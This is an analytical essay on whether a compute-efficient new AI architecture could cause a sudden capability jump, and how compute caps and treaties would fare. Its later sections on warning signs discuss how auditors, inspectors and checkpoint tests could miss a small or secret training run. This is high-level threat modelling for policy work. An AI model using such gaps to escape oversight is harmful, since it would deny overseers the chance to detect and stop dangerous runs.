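A small outside team would have to hire such people or do without them. Reflection shows that a new company can assemble the necessary skills, though its founders had worked at Google DeepMind. It also had 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for reinforcement learning, equivalent to more than 20,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these could deliver about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a month, 1,000 times what Byrnes thinks human-level AI would need.

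### Whether the chips are free

Nearly all of the world's AI chips are already in use. If OpenAI diverted the half of its compute that serves users to training a new architecture, its products would slow down or shut off, and paying customers would notice within minutes. Many of the chips that serve users are also spread across separate sites, without the fast connections that a large training run needs.

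Research chips are easier to reassign because a company can postpone experiments without breaking a promise to customers. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other development work, and only a minority to the final training runs of released models. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been 6% of OpenAI's total at the end of 2025, or 12% of the half it kept for research and training. OpenAI could therefore have spent 10^26 FLOP on a new method within a month while continuing most of its other research.

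The technical side of the change is quick. Engineers regularly save the state of a training run, so they can stop it and resume later from nearly the same point. In tests at ByteDance, restarting a job on 16,384 GPUs from scratch took about 13 minutes, while an update that kept the existing setup took about one minute. Moving to a very different architecture would also require compatible code, but the company would not have to move or rewire the chips.

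The decision would probably take longer than the restart. Research teams compete for chips, and managers usually want a series of successful experiments before they approve a large run. A surprising result that held up at several model sizes could persuade them within days or weeks. Unless Byrnes is right that ten H100s would be enough, a small team outside the company would first have to persuade someone to lend or rent it the chips, and might have to reveal its discovery to do so.

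### How much of a large gain would survive

A very efficient method could waste a lot of compute and still be an improvement. Code as careless as the first version Byrnes imagines in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* would make it 20 times less efficient, and a mistake in the recipe as wasteful as Kaplan's at 10^23 FLOP would add another factor of seven, for a combined loss of 140 times. The table shows what would remain of three gains after this loss and converts the result into years at the rate used earlier, a 400-fold increase in effective compute every two years.

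| Gain with good code and a good recipe | Gain with both problems | Years of overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold | 7-fold | 0.7 |
| 10,000-fold | 70-fold | 1.4 |
| 250,000-fold | 1,800-fold | 2.5 |

A 1,000-fold gain would survive these problems, but most of it would come gradually, perhaps over several months, as engineers fixed the code and the recipe. People inside the company would see a series of improvements on the same chips. This would still be much faster than ordinary AI progress.

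Byrnes expects researchers to finish most of the tuning while the method is still obscure. This is plausible for kernels, because slow code delays even small experiments, which gives researchers a reason to fix it early. Mistakes in the recipe can stay hidden for longer if they do little harm in small runs, as Kaplan's did.

How much the developers can prepare in advance therefore depends on how large the final run has to be. If ten H100s are enough, they can test everything at full size before anyone else takes an interest, but if the method needs 10^26 FLOP, they won't run into some of the most expensive problems until they use the large cluster.

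## Whether today's AI systems would shorten the work

Much of the reason to expect a delay is the engineering work a new architecture would need. People spent years writing fast code for transformers, finding settings that work at scale and tracking down failures. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, so the next architecture might need far less time. How much less depends on what the AI systems can do and on how much of those years people spent waiting for experiments to finish.

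### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code in September 2026, according to the stock market filing covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Winsome Marketing reports that the share was above 80% in May and in the low single digits before February 2025.

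This measure counts code that engineers accept into the company's codebase. It leaves out the work of choosing what to build, designing experiments and interpreting results, and it counts a line of routine testing code the same as a line of a new kernel. In a post about the 90% threshold, Redwood Research guessed that engineers at that point would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

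By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers were also shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, considers a case in which researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every result requires both. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as many results and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI also speeds up the other work or that much of the extra code achieves little. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

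Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a broader measure that is meant to cover the rest of the research. It estimates the share of AI research and development that AI performs itself. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led it. The share also does not measure speed. It would rise if Claude took on many low-priority projects that nobody would otherwise have started, even if the important projects took as long as before.

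Staff surveys are weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that little could be learned from the report's survey of model use, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to estimate how much AI speeds them up.

### How much faster the models improve

METR then tried to measure the speed-up from its results. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They relied in part on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this index has risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025.

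The estimate is rough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests, and 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

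Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower than METR's. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

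The doubling surprised some specialists. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### Tests on chip code and new designs

Tests of particular skills give a better idea of what AI could do for an unfamiliar architecture. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and revise programs, had made an important kernel for its Gemini models 23% faster, even though engineers had already tuned it. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, since the kernel took up only a small part of the total time. On an internal optimisation task from AI research, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person working four to eight hours.

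Code can be sped up 52 times only if it is very wasteful to begin with, and the first code for a new architecture may well be. Byrnes guessed that careless early code could be 20 times slower than necessary. If AI removed most of that waste in a few days, it would eliminate one of the main delays.

AI systems have also begun to design architectures. In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), Liu and colleagues used a system called ASI-Arch to invent and test variants of linear attention. It ran 1,773 experiments using 20,000 GPU-hours, and they reported 106 designs that improved on earlier ones. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could supply those GPU-hours in 12 minutes. But the experiments used small models from a single family of designs, and gains of this kind often shrink at larger scale. The AI research system Qiushi Engine also led the BabyLM leaderboard by only a small margin.

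Neither system found anything like a new paradigm, but both could do the repetitive part of developing one, in which researchers try hundreds of variants and keep those that work.

### Byrnes's expectation and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary research tools that would help people find the next paradigm without changing the pace very much. Anthropic's record is evidence against this. If AI accounts for most of a doubling in the pace of progress, it already contributes far more than an ordinary tool.

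Byrnes could answer that all this progress took place within the old paradigm. Claude was trained on a vast amount of text about transformers, and Anthropic can score each change with established tests. A new paradigm might depend on an idea that no one has written down, and the speed at which Claude improves language models is only indirect evidence that it could find such an idea.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis to argue that a problem could defeat people for more than a century and still have a simple solution. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Volunteers checked it within a day, and the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct.

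Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Language models can therefore contribute ideas to problems that people have failed to solve, at least with an expert to direct them. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's view that imitating human text limits them to roughly what people already know.

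The proof gives less support to his belief in simple solutions. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may exist, but nobody has found one.

Mathematics also differs from AI research in that a computer can check a proof without an experiment, while a new learning algorithm has to be trained before anyone knows how good it is. But if Byrnes is right about how much compute is needed, this is a small obstacle. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could run 10,000 of his two-week, ten-chip tests at once, and language models could supply the candidate algorithms. If his expectation about language models is wrong, the sudden jump he describes might come sooner.

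### Coding time and waiting time

A simple example shows why faster coding may not shorten a project by much. Suppose a new architecture would take 36 months to reach the largest training runs, about as long as the transformer took to reach GPT-3's scale. Engineers spend 24 of those months writing and correcting code and 12 waiting for test runs, and they cannot continue until they have the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast and the test runs take as long as before, the project takes:

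24 / 10 + 12 = 14.4 months

The project is 2.5 times as fast. If coding became 100 times as fast, the project would still take just over 12 months. If engineers had originally spent only 12 months on code and 24 waiting, the project would take about 25 months after a tenfold speed-up in coding.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic has already run into a version of it. Once Claude wrote most of the code, human review became the constraint because people could not keep up.

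But engineers can shorten the waiting time by running several tests at once, stopping bad ones early or spreading a test over more chips. A two-week run on 1,000 chips would take about three and a half hours on 100,000 if the work divided perfectly. With an overhang, a new architecture's test runs would be small compared with existing clusters. If more chips also cut the 12 months of waiting tenfold, the project would take 3.6 months. A company would have to take those chips from other experiments, which it would do only if it already believed in the method.

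Better judgement also helps, because researchers who choose well need fewer tests. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web, Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### How much labour it takes to double the pace

People who accept METR's doubling still disagree about how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, sets out one calculation. In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she begins with the fact that effective compute grows through both chips and algorithms. If the growth in chips does not speed up, algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. When algorithms contribute a share s of normal growth, doubling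 the total requires them to improve faster by a factor of:

1 + 1/s

With Epoch AI's rates of fivefold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, s is about 0.4, so algorithms would have to improve about 3.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the speed-up is uncertain.

She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes the pace of algorithmic progress proportional to √(labour × experiments). With the same number of experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, so her range becomes 4 to 9. The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research speeds up, so she raises her estimate of the current speed-up in labour to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

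Other estimates of this relationship vary widely. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it then observed, or about 40-fold given its reported fourfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a fivefold acceleration of labour would be enough, and puts the figure in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, at about eightfold.

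The gap between Redwood Research's guess and Anthropic's matters more as AI improves. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of labour, making labour 100 times as fast would make overall progress about seven times as fast under Redwood's guess and 2.4 times as fast under Anthropic's.

### Whether AI research could accelerate by itself

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves its own software, the better software does more research, and progress keeps accelerating without more chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has made the most detailed case that this could happen. His argument depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far, a number he calls r.

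Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is above 1, this extra research more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. With r at 1.2, the middle of Davidson's range, each doubling of efficiency would take about 11% less time than the one before. With r at 0.8, each would take about 19% more. Davidson's full range, 0.4 to 3.6, includes both outcomes.

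Writers at Epoch AI object mainly that this calculation leaves out the limit compute places on experiments. They argue that labour cannot easily replace compute in AI research, because researchers learn which ideas work by training models. If a company had a million tireless researchers but no additional chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. OpenAI's heavy use of compute for experiments and the University of Chicago team's finding about the biggest past advances both fit this view.

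Davidson accepts that experiments would eventually limit progress but doubts that they would do so early. AI researchers could design more informative experiments and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also make each experiment cheaper, so a fixed number of chips could run more of them. In a common economic model of two inputs that partly replace each other, the limit can be quite high:

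pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and a negative value means they are poor substitutes. With experiments fixed at 1, unlimited labour can raise the pace at most 32-fold if ρ is −0.2, but only twofold if ρ is −1. Nobody has measured ρ for a research team that is mostly AI.

METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further. That is evidence for Davidson's side, though Anthropic removed the underlying analysis from the public version. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, so the finding does not show what would happen if the supply stayed fixed. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to forecast where automated AI research will lead.

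Whether AI would shorten the work depends on how much compute the new architecture needs. If it needs about as much as today's models, each experiment uses a lot of compute and Epoch AI's objection applies in full. If it needs only ten chips, researchers can run as many experiments as they like, and labour is scarcer than compute. AI would therefore speed up the work most for architectures that need the least compute, which are also the ones that allow the largest jump on existing chips.

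### Two opposite effects

AI help could make a jump more sudden by shortening the time a new architecture takes to mature. Work that took three years for the transformer might take a few months, and most of it might happen inside one company. But AI also speeds up ordinary progress. At the earlier rate of 15-fold a year, a 1,000-fold gain equals about 2.6 years of overall progress. If progress is twice as fast, the same gain equals about 15 months. If progress is ten times as fast, the gain equals about three months and would be hard to distinguish from the usual improvement between models.

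Transformers also keep improving while the new method matures, which reduces its advantage. The table starts with a method that would be 1,000 times as efficient as today's transformers once mature. It assumes that transformer algorithms normally improve threefold a year and that none of those improvements help the new method.

| Time to mature | Speed of transformer research compared with normal | Improvement in transformers meanwhile | Advantage left |
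|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 1× | 27-fold | 37-fold |
| 14.4 months | 3.5× | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.5× | 3-fold | about 300-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10× | 27-fold | 37-fold |
| 14.4 months | 10× | 500,000-fold | none |

The first and fourth rows end with the same advantage because AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, but outsiders have a tenth of the time to react. The jump grows only if AI helps the new method more than it helps transformers, as in the third row. In the last row, AI helps transformers so much more that the new method is obsolete before it is ready. However, transformers may run out of improvements long before they gain a factor of 500,000.

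Today's AI systems might speed up work on transformers more than work on a new architecture, or the reverse. They are better at working on transformers than on unfamiliar designs, which offer far less code and far fewer papers to learn from, and companies direct most of their AI labour at transformers. But a young method has more obvious faults to correct, and its tests are cheaper if it needs little compute. A company could also move its AI systems to the new method as soon as the first results looked good, whereas human specialists would need months to learn it.

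## Warning signs, and the effect of limits on training

If a new architecture matured within a few months inside one company, people elsewhere would have little time to react. The table lists five signs that might come before a jump. In Byrnes's sudden account, a small team trains a superhuman AI on about ten H100s. In Greenblatt's gradual account, a large company first runs an inefficient version on a huge cluster.

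| Sign | Sudden account | Gradual account | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In small experiments, error falls unusually fast as compute grows | Probably, but on tasks few people follow | Yes, perhaps for years | Only if the researchers publish |
| Unusually good results for the compute used | Yes, but perhaps only shortly before the jump | Yes, repeatedly | Only if the developer discloses the compute |
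| A company moves many chips to a new method | Not before the jump | Yes | Rarely |
| Researchers stop publishing on a topic | Perhaps not | Probably, once the method looks valuable | Yes, but it is hard to interpret |
| Weaker versions appear during a training run | Yes, for days or weeks | Yes, for months, and in earlier models too | No |

### What people could see before a jump

Checking for a steep scaling curve takes little compute, as Gundlach and colleagues showed by comparing small transformers with LSTMs. But the comparison works only if both methods do the same task. If the new method learned by acting in a simulated world, researchers could not compare its curve with a language model's. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will develop through the work of researchers who experiment with toy models and publish what they find, so the evidence might be public but go unnoticed.

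People can recognise unusually good results for the compute used only if they know how much compute that was. Outsiders had that figure for DeepSeek's V3 but rarely have it for today's leading models. False alarms are another problem. Sapient's tiny puzzle-solving model looked like a breakthrough in June 2025, and ARC Prize published its tests of the claim in August. Two months of checking would be fast enough if the jump took two years, but too slow to help if a developer could finish the dangerous run in three days.

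A data centre looks the same from outside whichever algorithm it runs. Customers would notice slower service if a company took chips away from them, but the company could switch 100,000 research chips to a new method without any outward sign. Auditors inside the company would be more likely to notice. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed giving auditors extensive internal access to check how much compute goes to customers, to safety research and to improving the models. Auditors with that access could spot a large transfer of chips, but they would be unlikely to spot a transfer of ten H100s among OpenAI's 1.7 million.

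A sudden drop in publication can also be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. The same inference is harder in AI because the leading companies already publish little about their methods. It would work better for a small academic field whose members suddenly stopped publishing or all joined the same company. In Byrnes's account, researchers might keep publishing until the jump, since they would not know how close they were.

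The last sign, weaker versions within one training run, would appear under both accounts. Engineers can test each version they save during a run. AlphaGo Zero took about a day to surpass the best human players, so a team that tested it every hour would have seen the rise and could have stopped the run. But Byrnes expects AIs built on the next paradigm to keep learning after training, so one might fail a test and work out the answer later. A poor score would then be less reassuring than it is for a language model.

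### The gap between internal and released models

Even steady progress can look sudden to people who see only the released models. If effective compute grows by a factor R each year and a company releases a model every m months, the public sees steps of:

R^(m/12)

The table uses the earlier rate of 15-fold a year and a pace twice as fast, which METR found at Anthropic. Twice as fast means 15-fold every six months, or 225-fold a year (15 × 15).

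| Time between releases | Step at the earlier pace | Step at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 15-fold |
| 12 months | 15-fold | 225-fold |

Employees would see no jump in any of these cases, because effective compute would grow month by month, by about 25% at the earlier pace and 57% at the faster one. But if the company held back its models for a year at the faster pace and then released them, the public would get two years of progress at the earlier pace in a single day.

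Releases became less regular in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, which delayed some launches. The company also postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The pretraining delay slows progress both inside and outside the company, whereas the release pause only widens the gap between Anthropic's internal models and its public ones.

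People inside the companies also know earlier when the pace changes. In September, before METR's estimate for Anthropic, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

A large jump between public releases is weak evidence for Byrnes's account, because months of unreleased progress would look the same. Unreleased progress also weakens Christiano's argument that weaker AI will transform the economy first, since an AI that a company uses only for its own research does little for the rest of the economy.

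The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Companies would then probably release most models before using them to build the next ones, rather than after, and outsiders would have time to study them.

### Whether a cap on training makes the later jump larger

Some people oppose a slowdown because they think it would lead to a sudden jump in capabilities later. OpenAI made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in February 2023, saying that reaching human-level AI sooner would probably make the takeoff slower because there would be less of a compute overhang, meaning fewer chips built up in advance. Some supporters of a slowdown acknowledge this danger. The AI Futures Project describes compute kept out of AI development by an international agreement as "dry tinder" that could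 cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed.

A small model shows how large the effect might be. Suppose the world's stock of chips grows by a factor g each year, algorithms become a times as efficient each year, and a law holds the largest training run at its present size for T years. During the cap, effective compute can grow only through better algorithms, so it rises by a factor of a^T. When the cap ends, developers can use all the chips that factories have added in the meantime, so effective compute rises at once by a further factor:

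jump = g^T

Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that computing capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. With threefold algorithmic progress and a five-year cap, the model gives a 119-fold jump. The other rows of the table assume lower rates, for cases where the cap also slows chip building, research or both.

| Case | Chips, per year | Algorithms, per year | Growth during the cap | Jump when it ends | Total after five years |
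|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.6× | 3× | – | none | 29,000-fold |
| Cap changes nothing else | 2.6× | 3× | 243-fold | 119-fold | 29,000-fold |
| Cap slows research | 2.6× | 1.5× | 8-fold | 119-fold | 900-fold |
| Cap slows chip building | 1.3× | 3× | 243-fold | 4-fold | 900-fold |
| Cap slows both | 1.3× | 1.5× | 8-fold | 4-fold | 28-fold |

The second row shows the worst case for a cap, in which a jump does occur. At Greenblatt's rate, a 119-fold gain equals about 1.6 years of overall AI progress. But the jump only takes AI to the level it would have reached without a cap, and people have had five extra years to prepare. It would probably not happen overnight, because nobody would have recent experience with such large training runs, and mistakes in a scaling recipe often show up only at full size.

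Critics of the argument doubt that companies would keep buying chips they could not use for training. Epoch AI gives two reasons why spending on chips has so far risen as algorithms improved: better algorithms make larger training runs more worthwhile, and they make AI services cheaper, which attracts more use. A cap on training would remove only the first reason, so chip building would probably slow but not stop. Growth in demand would then depend on how useful the capped models were. If they could do a large share of office work, companies might buy chips as fast as before, just to run them.

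Critics also expect a cap to slow research, because people discover better algorithms by training models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in a forecast of AI's time horizon, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do, based on how long they take a skilled person. In the paper's model, spending on compute also funds the experiments that improve algorithms, and the time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. However, the model assumes no software intelligence explosion and extrapolates trends from 2019 to 2025, so it offers little guidance on a new paradigm.

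A cap would make scale-dependent gains, which grow with compute, harder to notice, as the critics say. But if researchers found a method with such gains during the cap anyway, it would add to the jump afterwards. If the method's advantage over the transformer grew as compute to the power of 0.33, the 119-fold jump would be equivalent to a jump of nearly 600-fold for a transformer. A cap might also push companies to look harder for efficient methods, since they could no longer improve their models by making training runs larger.

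A cap on training might also increase the number of developers able to make a sudden jump in capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency lets more developers reach a given level of performance and raises the best performance anyone can reach. A cap limits the leaders' largest runs, but other developers can still catch up. When the cap ended, governments might have to watch dozens of companies instead of a handful.

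### Proposals to limit compute or algorithms

The strictest recent proposal, the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times GPT-3's compute and one five-thousandth of what a frontier run probably uses in late 2026. According to Forethought, the draft also notes that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers who stayed within the limit would match today's largest runs in about eight years. The draft therefore also proposes banning research into better algorithms, though it describes such bans as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

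Forethought thinks the ban is less necessary than the draft suggests, because most past gains in pre-training depended on growing compute. If efficiency at a fixed amount of compute doubles every 13 months, developers would need about 13 years to make up the 5,000-fold difference. If it doubles every six years or slightly faster, as it has since the transformer was introduced, they would need about 70 years. These slower rates leave out most of the gains from better data and from training models to reason, so developers would probably need less time.

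*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Training runs would grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035, while both countries tried to slow the improvement of algorithms. One reason for letting compute grow while slowing algorithms is that a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

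Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, explains that both countries would raise a ceiling on AI's abilities at the same rate, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses. Billions of these AIs would then spend years working out how to make stronger ones safe. The pause could create another overhang, because the chips would be running AIs instead of training better ones. Partly for this reason, *AI 2040* includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to destroy each other's chips, meant to deter either side from breaking the deal.

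The plan would also make all AI research public. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this the "beating heart" of the proposal, since countries could decide what to forbid only if they could see what everyone was doing. Outsiders would see the scaling curves that companies now keep private. Companies would have less reason to search for new methods if they had to share them, but any discovery would reach every secret project at once.

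Forethought doubts that anyone can slow algorithmic progress while compute grows a million-fold, because methods that depend on scale would become easy to find. By this reasoning, the draft treaty's cap would work better than its writers expect, and *AI 2040*'s plan to slow algorithmic progress would be less effective than expected.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies, and would put a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to build the next one. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Amodei suggests that the law set this wait at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily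 started with 14.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But such short waits would do little to build an overhang, since the world's stock of chips grows by only about a quarter in 90 days.

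### If Byrnes is right about compute

None of these limits on compute would stop a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about what Byrnes thinks human-level AI needs. The draft treaty would allow runs 50 times as large. Another proposal, from the AI Futures Project, would make US companies use, for example, 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% of OpenAI's late-2025 chips could still do the arithmetic for more than 4,000 runs of the size Byrnes estimates in a month. Amodei's wait would not help either, because a small team with a new algorithm might not need a frontier model.

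*AI 2040* would fail for a similar reason. Its planners expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and they calculate that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But 1.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2026 would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 39,000 of Byrnes's runs a month. Astral Codex Ten accepts that no deal between distrustful countries can work once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, since anyone could hide a few machines. In the plan, that problem is meant to be years away, but if Byrnes is right, it would begin as soon as someone found the algorithm.

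One reader asked how Plan A accounts for a secret project that develops a brain-like architecture. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* said that sudden architectural improvements that work with far less than frontier compute seem rare, and that nothing in the plan would obviously make them more likely. This is a reasonable answer for an average year, but the plan has to last for more than a decade, and cheaper chips would let more people search for such improvements.

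Only controls on research would address the discovery of a more efficient architecture. The draft treaty includes them, but inspectors would have to watch people who work on small models with ordinary equipment. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to do this that the idea is not worth discussing.

The limits would work much better if the new method were very efficient but still needed 10^26 FLOP. That is 100 times the draft treaty's limit and would take 100,000 H100s a month, so inspectors would have a large cluster to look for. The plan in *AI 2040* would still be vulnerable, because the chips it expects to go undetected could finish the run in about four days if one government had them all in one place.
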